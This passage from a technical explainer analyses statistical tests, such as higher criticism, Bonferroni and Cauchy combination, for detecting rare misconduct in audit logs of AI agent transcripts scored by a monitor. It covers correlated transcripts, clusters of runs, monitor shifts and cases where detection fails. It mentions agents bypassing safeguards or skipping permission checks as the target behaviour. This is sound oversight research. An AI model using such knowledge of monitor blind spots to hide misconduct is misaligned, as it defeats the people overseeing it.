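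Donoho and Jin used an empirical null in the leukaemia study mentioned earlier, which compared gene activity in 27 patients with one form of the disease and 11 with another. Even after they standardised the scores in Efron's way, simulating from the normal curve gave a p-value of about 0.00005, while shuffling gave 0.01.

They shuffled each gene's measurements among the patients separately, so the shuffled genes were independent of one another, as in the simulation. Correlation between genes therefore cannot explain the gap between the two p-values, so the shape of the scores is the likelier cause. The separate shuffling also means that the larger p-value, 0.01, does not account for correlation. In a second study, of lung cancer, the score was 13.3 and the choice of method did not change the conclusion, since the p-value was below 0.00001 by simulation and below 0.001 by shuffling.

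Shuffling worked because each gene had 38 measurements. *Anomaly Detection for a Large Number of Streams* (Stoepker, Castro and colleagues, 2020) develops shuffling into a complete test for data from many streams, such as failure readings from many machines. The test averages each stream, counts how many averages exceed each of a series of thresholds, and computes a version of higher criticism from the counts. It then repeatedly shuffles the observations across all the streams and recomputes the score. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data. If all the non-anomalous observations are independent and share one distribution, the false alarm rate is correct at any sample size, whatever that distribution is. With long enough streams, the test also reaches the same detection boundary as a test that uses the known distribution.

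The method fails with only one observation per stream, because shuffling single scores between streams leaves the same collection of scores. An audit team therefore can't apply it to individual transcripts, but it could treat each account as a stream. With 1,000 accounts and 48 transcripts from each, the team could test whether a few accounts have higher scores than random shuffling across accounts would plausibly produce. The test would need no calibration set, and a new monitor version that raised every score equally would not trigger it.

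It would, however, react to any lasting difference between accounts. A security engineer who examines malware all day will have high scores every week for innocent reasons. Stoepker and colleagues handled a similar problem with daily COVID-19 cases in Dutch municipalities by modelling the expected pattern and testing what was left over. *Sparse Anomaly Detection Across Referentials* (2023) replaces the observations with ranks and offers a more flexible test than the permutation method. An audit team could try the modelling approach by subtracting each account's usual score, provided it has transcripts from before any misconduct began.

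## What happens to the test when transcripts are correlated?

The critical values for higher criticism assume independent transcripts, but transcripts that share an account, a template or a date often have correlated scores. Correlation doesn't change the expected number of small p-values. If each innocent transcript has a 0.1% chance of a p-value at or below 0.001, a clean log of 10,000 will contain ten such p-values on average, however closely the transcripts are related. But the count in any one log can be much further from ten than it would be if the transcripts were independent.

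*Diverse correlation structures in gene expression data* (2007) shows how much correlation can increase the variability of false discoveries, using repeated resampling of real gene measurements. The number of false discoveries averaged about four for both the original genes and a transformed version of the data with much weaker correlation. The standard deviation was about 8 for the transformed data and 46 for the original genes, and the worst run on the original genes produced 1,021 false discoveries.

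How much harm correlation does to the test depends on which transcripts move together.

| Pattern | Which scores move together | Example | Does a larger log help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range dependence | Those of near neighbours in the log | Consecutive runs during a brief outage | Yes |
| Clusters | Those in the same group | Runs that share a prompt template | Yes, if it adds new clusters |
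| Shared shift | Those of all or most transcripts | A new monitor version | No |

### Short-range dependence

Suppose the scores of consecutive transcripts have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, to 0.25 for transcripts two places apart and 0.125 for three. Hall and Jin report that dependence that fades this quickly has no first-order effect on higher criticism, meaning it doesn't change how the statistic grows with the size of the log.

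This correlation can still matter a little in a log of fixed size. If the scores follow the normal curve, it raises the variance of the count at the 0.001 threshold by about 13%, which would lower the score of 4.43 from the invented log of 10,000 to about 4.16. At the 0.05 threshold the variance rises by about 69%, so the correction is larger. Neither percentage increases as the log gets longer.

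The exact distribution of the statistic is harder to work out. Qiu calls its behaviour under dependence "largely an open question", but derived a limiting distribution for normal scores whose dependence weakens with distance. The result holds only if the scan leaves out a narrow range of thresholds at each end.

However, position in the log is a poor guide to which transcripts are related. Runs that use the same template may be scattered over a month among hundreds of unrelated runs, so it makes more sense to treat each template's runs as a cluster.

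### The variance factor for clusters

Suppose a clean log of N transcripts consists of clusters of m transcripts, with different clusters independent of each other. Whether a transcript passes the threshold α is a yes-or-no outcome with variance α(1 − α). Let ρ_t be the correlation between two of these outcomes in the same cluster. It is 0 if the transcripts are independent and 1 if they always pass or fail together.

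The variance of the number that pass in one cluster is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

mα(1 − α) + m(m − 1)ρ_t α(1 − α) = mα(1 − α) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ_t]

The variances of the N/m clusters add up to Nα(1 − α)[1 + (m − 1)ρ_t], so clustering multiplies the variance by the factor in brackets. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits it to Leslie Kish's work of 1965. Dividing N by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent transcripts that would carry as much information. Tukey's score has to be divided by the square root of the design effect, because its denominator understates the standard deviation by that factor.

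In the invented log, 24 transcripts had p-values at or below 0.001, when ten would be expected by chance. Suppose the log consists of 1,000 clusters of ten transcripts.

| Correlation between crossings, ρ_t | Variance factor | Effective sample size | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 4.43 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3,571 | 2.65 |
| 1 (identical copies) | 10 | 1,000 | 1.40 |

HC+ needs a score of about 3.2 to raise an alarm at the 5% level. The original 4.43 passes easily, but 2.65 does not.

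With identical copies, transcripts pass the 0.001 threshold ten at a time. On average one cluster passes in a clean log, but two or more pass in about 26% of clean logs, so a count of 20 transcripts is unremarkable. In another 37% of clean logs no transcript passes, which would happen in only about one log in 22,000 if the transcripts were independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes this second effect in red-team evaluations. Clustering makes a test more likely to find nothing, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than the number of prompts suggests.

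The formula assumes clusters of equal size. If sizes differ, m must be replaced by the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by N, an average that gives large clusters much more weight. In a log with 9,000 unrelated transcripts and one cluster of 1,000, this weighted average is about 101. With ρ_t = 0.2, the variance factor is 21, so the one cluster makes the score's standard deviation more than four times too large. Using the ordinary average cluster size, 1.1, would miss almost all of this increase.

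### How strong is the correlation within a cluster?

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared the usual standard errors on language model tests with ones that allow for clusters of related questions. On MGSM, which has 250 maths questions each translated into ten languages, allowing for clusters made the standard error 1.88 times as large. This implies a correlation of about 0.28 between answers to the same question. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the standard error was 3.05 times as large, so its 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,030 independent ones.

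*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers had an effective sample size of 407.

Repeated verdicts from one model on the same item may be the best guide to how near-identical transcripts affect the test. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per item. On the half-correct, half-incorrect part of their benchmark, the correlation ρ between verdicts on the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Asking more often would barely help, because the effective number of independent verdicts cannot exceed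 1/ρ. For the most correlated model in one set of tests, going from ten verdicts to twenty would raise the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123.

A ρ_t of 0.2 is therefore not extreme for runs that share a template, although these studies measured common outcomes and an audit depends on rare ones. The correlation problem may be worse in red-team logs. Kaur counts an adaptive campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last reply. None of the nine public disclosures by AI developers that Kaur reviewed reported the correlation needed to calculate the effective sample size.

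### Correlation at extreme thresholds

A team might estimate ρ_t at the 5% threshold, where it has plenty of data, and use the same figure at the 0.001 threshold. Whether that is safe depends on why the scores are correlated.

The table compares two kinds of ten-transcript clusters. In one, the scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. In the other, each transcript has a 45% chance of taking a score shared across the cluster and otherwise gets an independent score, as might happen if many runs are near-duplicates.

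| Threshold | ρ_t, normal scores | Variance factor | ρ_t, near-duplicates | Variance factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 2.1 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 2.8 |

The clusters are indistinguishable at 0.05, but at 0.001 the corrected score for the invented log would be 3.6 with normal scores and 2.65 with near-duplicates.

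The normal column falls because an extreme score becomes less and less predictive of an extreme score in a related transcript. The threshold for 0.001 is 3.09 standard deviations, and a transcript that passes it scores about 3.4 on average. With a correlation of 0.5, we would expect a related transcript to score only about 1.7, so it would still have to score unusually far above that expectation to reach 3.09.

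In *Robustness of multiple testing procedures against dependence*, Clarke and Hall (2009) proved a general version of this for scores built from sums of nearby random disturbances. If the disturbances have light tails, as in a normal distribution, an extreme score usually requires several moderately large disturbances to coincide. This rarely happens for the neighbouring score too, so extreme scores stop clustering as the threshold rises. With very heavy tails, one disturbance can be large enough to push several scores over the threshold together. A template phrase that sharply raises the monitor's scores would have much the same effect in an audit log.

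Near-duplicate transcripts can also have jointly normal scores, if the correlation is close enough to 1. With a correlation of 0.99, when one transcript passes the 0.001 threshold, its near-duplicate also passes about 80% of the time. The share is only slightly lower at a threshold of 0.0001.

### Hall and Jin's blocks

Hall and Jin studied this near-duplicate case in a model where dependence becomes stronger as the log grows. They place n normal scores in a row and give two scores that are k places apart the correlation

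max(0, 1 − k^a / n^b)

The correlation is close to 1 for near neighbours and reaches zero at a distance of n^κ, where κ = b/a. They proved that if one score passes a high threshold, almost all of the next n^κ scores very probably pass it too. Higher criticism therefore behaves as if the data consisted of blocks of n^κ identical scores, which reduces the effective sample size from n to n^(1 − κ).

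In a log of a million transcripts with κ = 1/3, each block contains 100 transcripts and the effective sample size is 10,000. If κ is 1 or more, the entire log acts like a single observation. The blocks are an approximation, since the correlation fades gradually with no boundary between blocks.

For independent scores, the number above a threshold t has a variance of roughly n × e^(−t²/2), ignoring powers of t. Hall and Jin proved that in their model, with κ below 1, the variance is roughly n^(1 + κ) × e^(−t²/2). The extra factor of n^κ is the variance factor from the cluster formula, with m = n^κ and ρ_t close to 1.

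Since the standard deviation grows by a factor of n^(κ/2), the critical value has to grow by about the same factor, which is ten in the example. Higher criticism can still work with this larger critical value, but it needs more anomalies. For 100 anomalies among a million independent transcripts, the detection boundary is a shift of 2.15 standard deviations. At the same shift, higher criticism needs 1,000 anomalies when κ = 1/3.

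Hall and Jin tested their theory in simulations, with 100 runs per setting. In the setting with rarer anomalies, they used 65,536 scores and one critical value, rescaled by n^(κ/2). The test missed the anomalies in 4% of runs at κ = 0.1 and in 41% at κ = 0.4, even though they increased the number of anomalies from about 37 to 450. They also reduced the anomalies' strength from 3.2 to 2.6 standard deviations, as the theory prescribes. With about a million scores, the test missed the anomalies in at most 2% of runs. With 65,536 scores, the false alarm rate was 2% to 3% at the three higher values of κ but 25% at κ = 0.1, so the critical value was too low there.

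### Why the highest score is more robust

The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5% however the transcripts are correlated, because the chance that at least one innocent p-value falls to 0.05/N or below is at most N × 0.05/N. Identical copies make false alarms rarer, because a log with copies has fewer separate scores that could be extreme by chance.

The test also keeps its power in Hall and Jin's model. Anomalies scattered at random usually lie so far apart that their scores are almost independent, so the highest anomalous score is about as high as in an independent log. Hall and Jin proved that the highest-score test keeps its detection boundary even under a great deal of dependence.

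For 100 anomalies in a million transcripts, that boundary stays at 2.22 standard deviations, while the higher criticism boundary rises from 2.15 to about 4.3 when κ = 1/3. Higher criticism loses the advantage of counting moderately high scores when most of the variation in the count comes from blocks of related transcripts.

### A shared shift

Correlation can also be weak between any two transcripts but extend across the whole log. A simple model gives each innocent transcript the score

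√0.05 × W + √0.95 × Z

Z is a standard normal number drawn separately for each transcript, while W is drawn once for the entire log. W might represent a small change in the monitor. Any two scores have a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice in a plot of one against the other.

In a clean log of a million transcripts, about 1,000 should have a nominal p-value of 0.001 or less. The actual number depends on W.

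| Common component, W | Expected transcripts at or below 0.001 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 337 | −21 |
| 0 | 761 | −8 |
| 1 | 1,640 | 20 |
| 2 | 3,350 | 74 |

When W is one standard deviation above its mean, every transcript's score rises by √0.05, or 0.22 standard deviations. The number of crossings rises by about 640 and the Higher Criticism score is about 20, although the log contains no anomalies. At this threshold alone, about 31% of clean logs would score above 4. A scan over thresholds up to 1/2 would raise an alarm on nearly half of clean logs.

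The top rows show the opposite error. When W is zero, about 240 anomalous transcripts could pass the threshold without bringing the count above 1,000, so a log can contain a real problem and still have fewer small p-values than expected.

Adding transcripts makes false alarms worse because the shift, like any calibration error, adds to the score in proportion to the square root of the log's size. With W = 1, the score at 0.001 is about 2 in a log of 10,000 transcripts, 20 in a log of a million and 200 in a log of 100 million. A larger log gives a more precise estimate of the shifted rate, but it still contains only one draw of W, so it can't show how much the rate varies between logs.

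The cluster formula gives the same answer if we treat the entire log as one cluster. At the 0.001 threshold, ρ_t is only about 0.0007, but with a million transcripts the variance factor is about 720, which leaves an effective sample size of roughly 1,400. A larger log would barely increase the effective sample size, because its limit is 1/ρ_t.

By contrast, more data helps when correlation stays within clusters of limited size. *Average Power and λ-power in Multiple Testing Scenarios* (2018) simulated the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on correlated blocks of 100 tests and found that adding more tests solved the problem. Each new block was independent of the others, so the effective sample size kept growing. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) warns that screening systems cannot count on this, because additional correlated records add little information but just as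 many false positives.

Shifts of this kind are a practical concern for monitors. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets its thresholds on one collection of conversations, applies them unchanged to others, and notes that the false-positive rate there can differ from the target.

### Changes in the spread of scores

Correlation can also widen or narrow the distribution of innocent scores without moving its centre. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, found this in a breast cancer study of 3,226 genes, where the correlations between pairs of genes averaged about zero but had a standard deviation of 0.153. He calculated that correlation of this size could easily raise the standard deviation of the innocent scores from 1 to 1.10 in a given study. The expected number of innocent scores below −3 would then more than double,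 even though each score on its own follows the standard normal curve exactly.

Correlation can also make the distribution of scores narrower. In an HIV study with stronger correlation, the central scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.75, so the usual p-values were too large to reveal some possible discoveries. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure found 22 genes using the usual distribution and 180 using the narrower one.

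In Efron's example, p-values are valid only on average. Over many hypothetical repetitions, 0.1% of innocent scores would have a p-value of 0.001 or less, but in the one study the researchers ran, the share could be twice that or close to zero. A *Comment* (2008) on the paper says that under dependence "the notion of null distribution itself becomes unclear". An audit team has the same difficulty, because it must decide whether this week's innocent scores should resemble those of an average week or those of other innocent work done this week.

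### When the anomalies are clustered

The clusters discussed so far contain no misconduct, and a cautious team might keep only one randomly chosen transcript from each. That would remove the false evidence from near-duplicates, but it could also remove real evidence, because misconduct in several transcripts can have a common cause, such as a template with a badly worded instruction or a tool that lets agents skip a permission check.

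Keeping one transcript from each cluster of ten protects the team against a false alarm, but it also discards most of the evidence of real misconduct. Suppose the surplus of 14 transcripts in the invented log was real misconduct. After thinning, 1,000 transcripts remain, including on average only 1.4 of the 14 anomalous ones, and one p-value at or below 0.001 is expected by chance. The expected score is 1.40, the same as for identical innocent copies.

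Keeping the clusters intact can reveal problems that no single transcript would. If ten transcripts in a cluster each score one standard deviation too high, and their innocent variation is independent, their average is 3.2 of its own standard deviations too high. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) describes groups of accounts that cooperate to copy a model. A joint test caught campaigns built around a focused set of prompts in most weeks, while monitors that examined one account at a time caught nothing.

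Ordinary higher criticism can find clustered anomalies harder to detect than scattered ones. *Innovated Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Signals in Correlated Noise* (Hall and Jin, 2010) considers anomalies in clumps, with innocent scores that may be correlated over distances up to the clump length. Very small clumps make no difference in the large-log limit. With longer clumps, detection can become as hard as if the log size and the number of anomalies were both divided by the clump length. For example, 1,000 anomalies in a log of a million, in clumps of ten, could be as hard to detect as 100 anomalies among 100,000 independent transcripts. The detection boundary would then rise from zero to about 1.5 standard deviations.

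### Telling innocent causes from misconduct

Hall and Jin point out that shuffling the scores among the transcripts doesn't change the value of higher criticism. The statistic therefore can't show whether the smallest p-values came from 24 unrelated runs or from two templates.

A team that has recorded cluster membership can check this by counting the pairs of transcripts in the same cluster that both pass the 0.001 threshold. With 1,000 clusters of ten, a clean log contains about 0.05 such pairs on average if the transcripts are independent, and about nine if ρ_t is 0.2. If all 24 low p-values come from different clusters, correlation within clusters is unlikely to explain the surplus.

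Suppose instead that 14 of the 24 come from two new templates. Both templates may contain a harmless phrase that the monitor scores as suspicious, or both may lead agents to bypass a safeguard. Either explanation, or a mixture of the two, could produce exactly the same scores. The calibration set would help only if it contained runs from the same templates that were known to be innocent, which it can't if the templates are new.

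Efron explains the reason mathematically by treating a collection of scores as a mixture of an innocent distribution and an anomalous one. If the innocent distribution is unknown, we can move part of the anomalous distribution into it without changing the mixture. A small bump of high scores might therefore come from misconduct or from an unusual kind of innocent work, and we can't tell which, however much data we collect from the same mixture.

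A shared shift is easier to distinguish from a few strong anomalies, because the shift affects the whole range of thresholds. The table compares the average scores in two logs of a million transcripts. One has no anomalies but a common component W = 1, and the other has no shift but 100 anomalies, each four standard deviations too high.

| Threshold | Shared shift | 100 anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 181 | 0.1 |
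| 0.05 | 103 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 55 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 2.6 |
| 0.0001 | 6.8 | 6.1 |

At 0.0001 the logs look much alike, but at 0.5 only the shifted log has a surplus. A team that saw this surplus would have good reason to suspect a change that affected most transcripts. It still could not conclude that the change was harmless, because a new model that behaves slightly worse in every run could produce the same numbers.

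## Can the test be repaired for correlated transcripts?

The test needs no repair for some correlated logs. Qiu derived the limiting distribution for normal scores with fading dependence, and it is the same as for independent scores. The proof assumes that the pattern of dependence is the same throughout the log (stationarity) and that the correlations between one score and all later ones have a finite sum. It also requires a mixing condition, which limits how much everything up to one point in the log helps to predict the transcripts ℓ or more places later. That help must shrink at least as fast as exp(−aℓ^b) for some positive a and b.

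A log in time order would often fail this condition, because runs of one template may recur for months. The team could sort the log to group each template's runs together, so that dependence ends at the edge of each cluster. This is enough if the clusters are small and independent of each other. Sorting doesn't help with a shared shift, because two transcripts at opposite ends of the log are as correlated as neighbours. A new monitor version halfway through the log also breaks stationarity.

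The theorem is also of little use at realistic log sizes. Even under the mildest version of its conditions, the scan must start above (log N)^8/N and stop below 1/(log N)^1.5. For a million transcripts, the lower limit is about 1,300, but a threshold can't exceed 1. The two limits leave room for a scan only when there are more than about 300 trillion transcripts. Qiu's result helps explain why short-range correlation does little harm, but a team can't use it to set critical values.

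### Transforming the scores

Hall and Jin proposed innovated higher criticism, which removes the correlation before the test begins. Suppose two runs share a template and their innocent scores, X₁ and X₂, have a correlation of 0.6. The first score stays as it is. From the second we subtract the part that the first predicts, and divide by the standard deviation of what remains, √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8:

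Y₁ = X₁ and Y₂ = (X₂ − 0.6 X₁) / 0.8

If both transcripts are innocent, Y₁ and Y₂ are independent and follow the standard normal curve. Scores of 2.0 and 1.2, for example, become 2.0 and 0, because the second score is exactly what the first would lead us to expect. An anomaly that raises a score by two standard deviations has the following average effect:

| Anomalous transcript | Shift in Y₁ | Shift in Y₂ |
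|---|---|---|
| Second only | 0 | 2.5 |
| First only | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| Both | 2.0 | 1.0 |

For a whole log, the team factors the correlation matrix into a lower triangular matrix times its own transpose (the Cholesky factorisation) and multiplies the scores by the inverse of that triangular matrix. Each new score is the old one minus its best prediction from the earlier scores, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Time-series statisticians call the difference an innovation. The team then computes p-values from the new scores and runs higher criticism as usual.

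When only the first transcript is anomalous, some of the evidence appears in Y₂ as a shift of −1.5. The full version of the method recovers it by taking a weighted combination of Y₁ and Y₂, which has a shift of √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5. Combining b neighbouring scores makes the results correlated again, so Hall and Jin divide the statistic by √(2b − 1). They recommend a simulated critical value for collections of moderate size.

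They also proved that independence is the hardest case, provided the correlations are known and the anomalies are scattered at random. The table shows why. With independent scores, a lone anomaly would have a shift of 2.0 instead of 2.5. With a correlation of 0.95, the shift would be 6.4, because two innocent near-duplicates should score almost the same, so a large difference between them stands out. In the earlier example of short-range dependence, where neighbouring scores had a correlation of 0.5 that halved with each step, the boundary for 100 anomalies in a million falls from 2.15 standard deviations to 1.66. Ordinary higher criticism can't use the correlations this way because it doesn't take account of which scores are related.

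Hall and Jin compared ordinary higher criticism with the full innovated version in simulations where only adjacent scores were correlated, at 0.4. They added the false alarm rate to the rate of missed anomalies, at the cut-off that made the total smallest. With 500 scores, the total was 0.20 for the ordinary version and 0.03 for the innovated one. With 2,500 scores, the totals were 0.10 and 0.002. They didn't try much larger collections because those would have needed far more memory. A log of a million transcripts has about 500 billion pairs, but a team that is confident its clusters are independent can transform each one separately.

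The gain from the transformation depends on related transcripts rarely being anomalous together. Suppose ten runs of one template have scores with pairwise correlations of 0.5. If only the tenth is anomalous, a shift of one standard deviation becomes 1.35 after the transformation. If a badly worded instruction raises all ten scores by the same amount, the tenth score's shift shrinks to 0.13, because the other nine predict it. The transformation treats the shared shift as noise and subtracts most of it, even when that shift reflects misconduct.

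*Global Testing of Gaussian Means by Combining Marginal and Conditional Evidence* (Ghosh, Dobriban and Sarkar, 2026) addresses this problem by giving each item two p-values, one from its original score and one from its score adjusted for all the others. The combined p-value is either the larger of the two or twice the smaller, whichever is less. The method then applies a Bonferroni correction across items. It protects against choosing the wrong kind of score, but like any Bonferroni test it can't detect a surplus of moderately small p-values.

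### Where would the correlations come from?

Geneticists can estimate a correlation matrix because the same genetic variants occur in many people. In *Gene-based Higher Criticism methods for large-scale exonic single-nucleotide polymorphism data*, He and Wu (2011) used the known correlations between variants to build new versions of higher criticism, which had more power than the original version or a test based on the smallest p-value.

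A free-form transcript usually occurs only once, and a single pair of scores isn't enough to tell whether two transcripts tend to score high together. When the correlations are unknown, the method of Ghosh and colleagues needs an independent sample with more observations than there are scores to test. For a log of 1,000 transcripts, that would mean more than 1,000 innocent repetitions of the entire log. Their simulations include innovated higher criticism only where the correlations are known.

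Hall and Jin suggest learning the correlations from a longer record of the same process, if the noise behaves like a conventional time series. By their calculation, the record must be longer than the log by a factor greater than the number of anomalies. For 100 anomalies in a million transcripts, the record would need well over 100 million transcripts, all from a period in which the agents and the monitor behaved as they do now.

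A team could reduce the problem by assuming that every pair of runs from the same template has the same correlation. But when the correlation is high, the transformation is sensitive to small errors in the assumed value. If the team assumes 0.95 and the truth is 0.90, the transformed second score has a standard deviation of 1.4 instead of 1. About 1.4% of innocent transcripts in that position then get a p-value of 0.001 or less, instead of the expected 0.1%. The method also requires jointly normal scores. For other distributions, the transformed scores are uncorrelated but may still be dependent, as they would be if some runs were exact copies and others were unrelated.

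### Correcting the variance

Barnett, Mukherjee and Lin (2017), in *The Generalized Higher Criticism for Testing SNP-Set Effects in Genetic Association Studies*, leave the scores alone and change the denominator. They wanted to know whether a set of correlated genetic variants contains a few that affect a disease. At each threshold α, generalised higher criticism computes

(number of p-values at or below α − Nα) / (standard deviation of that number)

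and keeps the largest result. The method calculates the standard deviation from the correlation matrix by adding up how often each pair of innocent tests would pass the threshold together.

For equal clusters, the correction amounts to dividing each score by the square root of the variance factor at that threshold. The invented log of 10,000 transcripts, treated as 1,000 clusters of ten, gives these scores under the two kinds of correlation compared earlier:

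| Threshold | Uncorrected | Normal scores, correlation 0.5 | Near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 2.51 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.001 | 4.43 | 3.6 | 2.65 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The correction needs less information than the transformation does. A team that knows its clusters could use the calibration set to estimate how often two innocent transcripts in the same cluster both pass each threshold. Those estimates would be rough at the thresholds that matter most, because even with near-duplicates, a calibration set of 10,000 would contain only about nine pairs that both pass at 0.001, probably from a handful of clusters. Without known clusters, the calculation covers every pair in the log at every threshold, and *Higher Criticism Tuned Regression For Weak And Sparse Signals* (2020) warns that the complexity of this calculation can be a problem.

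Even with the correct standard deviation, the test can have the wrong false alarm rate. If each of the 1,000 clusters contains ten identical copies, five clusters that pass the 0.001 threshold by chance put 50 transcripts below it, and the corrected score is (50 − 10)/10 = 4.0. A score that high would occur in about one clean log in 32,000 if the count followed the normal curve, but it occurs in about one in 270 because the count rises ten at a time. The critical value therefore has to reflect how the counts are distributed. *An Omnibus Test for Detecting Multiple Phenotype Associations*, which applies the statistic to correlated traits, notes that its p-value can be calculated analytically from the correlations, but the accuracy of such a formula depends on how well the correlations are modeled.

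The correction also can't recover power lost to correlation. In the earlier model of a shared shift, where every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.05, the variance factor at 0.001 was about 720 for a million transcripts. If the shift were one standard deviation above its mean, the correction would lower a clean log's score from 20 to about 0.75, so the log would no longer raise an alarm. But a real problem would have to add about 3,400 transcripts to the expected 1,000 to reach a score of 4.

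The same idea works for the Berk–Jones test, which often had more power than higher criticism when the scores were independent. *Powerful gene set analysis in GWAS with the Generalized Berk-Jones statistic* (Sun, Hui and colleagues, 2019) presents a version for correlated statistics that needs no permutations.

### Testing clusters instead of transcripts

An audit team that knows which transcripts belong together, but not how strongly they are correlated, can give each cluster a single p-value:

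1. Group the transcripts by whatever links them, such as a template or an account.
2. Summarise each cluster by one number, for example its highest suspicion score.
3. Rank that number against the same summary for innocent clusters of similar size.
4. Run higher criticism on the cluster p-values.

The correlation inside a cluster no longer matters, because the calibration clusters have it too. A harmless phrase in a new template is also less of a problem. The team has no earlier runs of that template, but it can rank the whole template against older ones, some of which had harmless phrases that raised their scores. This works if the new templates, as a group, resemble the old ones.

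In the invented log, 24 transcripts have p-values at or below 0.001. If innocent transcripts are independent, about ten of the 1,000 clusters should contain at least one such transcript. If all 24 come from different clusters, the cluster-level score is 4.5, so the team loses nothing. If 14 come from two templates and the other ten are scattered, only 12 clusters pass and the score is 0.65. The test then raises no alarm, whether or not the two templates are harmless. Someone could read both templates, but a team that looked only at the test result would not know to read them.

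Summarizing each cluster by its highest score is good for finding a cluster with one bad run, while the average is better if a faulty template makes every run slightly worse. The team must choose one summary before it sees the results, or use both and divide its false alarm rate between them. It also needs many calibration clusters, since their number limits how small a cluster's p-value can be.

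Real clusters overlap, which makes the correlation harder to handle. Grouping by account leaves the correlation between accounts that use the same template, and grouping by template leaves the correlation between templates that one person uses. If the team merges all transcripts that share an account or a template, a few popular templates could join most of the log into one cluster.

The team can instead keep every transcript in the test and shuffle between the log and the calibration set, as it would for tied scores, but move each cluster as a unit. The shuffled logs then have the same correlation within clusters as the real one. In the leukaemia study, Donoho and Jin could have kept the correlation between genes by shuffling whole patients between the two disease groups.

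The result can depend on how the critical value is obtained. *Using a higher criticism statistic to detect modest effects* applied higher criticism to a genome-wide study of rheumatoid arthritis. The score exceeded the critical value from the limiting formula. It also exceeded the 90th percentile of an empirical null distribution, but not the 95th. A researcher who used only the formula would therefore have reported modest genetic effects that were not significant under the empirical distribution at the usual 5% level.

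Neither method deals with a shared shift unless the team treats each week as one cluster. The team could then compute the higher criticism score for every past week and rank the current week among them. An alarm at the 5% level needs at least 19 earlier weeks, and one at the 1% level needs 99, almost two years. Those weeks would all have to be clean and comparable, but few monitors stay unchanged for that long.

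### Combination rules that tolerate dependence

The Cauchy combination test, which Liu and Xie introduced in 2020, needs neither a correlation matrix nor a list of clusters. It turns each p-value into tan(π(1/2 − p)), averages the results to get T, and converts the average back into a single p-value:

p = 1/2 − arctan(T)/π

A uniform p-value transformed in this way follows the Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. The average of independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution as each variable. If the p-values are all identical, the average of their transformed values equals each one, so it also has that distribution. The test is therefore exact when the transcripts are independent or identical. For dependence between these extremes, it is often close to exact when the p-values are small.

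Because of this tolerance, agreement between p-values does little to strengthen the combined result. Fisher's method combined p-values of 0.06 and 0.07 into 0.027, but the Cauchy test gives 0.065. The second result doesn't count as new evidence in the Cauchy test because it could be a near-copy of the first.

Yang and Xue (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory for Combining Dependent p-Values for Global Hypothesis Testing*, measured how often each test rejects clean data at a nominal 5% level. In one experiment the correlation was autoregressive, so it fell with distance, from 0.8 between neighbours to 0.64 two places apart and lower beyond that. In another, every pair had the same correlation. The table gives the rejection rates for 400 p-values.

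| Correlation | Fisher, autoregressive | Cauchy, autoregressive | Fisher, all pairs equal | Cauchy, all pairs equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.2 | 8.3% | 5.0% | 30.8% | 6.8% |
| 0.4 | 12.9% | 5.2% | 36.2% | 9.7% |
| 0.6 | 18.8% | 5.5% | 36.6% | 9.3% |
| 0.8 | 26.8% | 5.9% | 35.5% | 7.0% |

Correlation barely affected the Cauchy test in the autoregressive columns, but those columns describe short-range dependence. Equal correlation between all pairs is closer to the effect of a new monitor version on an audit log, and there the test's false alarm rate nearly doubled. At a correlation of 0.5, the rate also rose with the number of p-values, from 8.7% for 100 to 10.5% for 800. (The p-values in the equal-correlation experiment came from a normal approximation, but the rates at zero correlation suggest this made little difference.) At a nominal level of 0.1%,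 the Cauchy test's false alarm rate stayed between 0.09% and 0.13% for every correlation in the table, while Fisher's method rejected up to 32% of the time. A team that uses the Cauchy test should therefore set a strict level.

Yang and Xue did not include higher criticism, and an audit log is much larger than their collections. In a large log, the Cauchy test behaves much like a Bonferroni correction. For a log of 10,000, T must reach 6.3 to raise an alarm at the 5% level. A single p-value of 0.000005, which is also the Bonferroni limit, is enough. The surplus of 14 p-values near 0.001 in the invented log would raise T by only about 0.45. The test is robust because it relies on the few smallest p-values, but this also makes it less sensitive to the scattered, moderate evidence that higher criticism was designed to find.

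Tests of this kind are also fairly robust to a shift in one particular log. If the shared component in the earlier model is one standard deviation above its mean, a Bonferroni test on a clean log of 10,000 raises a false alarm about 8% of the time instead of 5%. A higher criticism scan up to 1/2 would almost certainly raise one, with a score of about 18 at the largest threshold. But Yang and Xue show that a combination test is unreliable when its individual p-values are badly wrong in the tail, even if they are independent.

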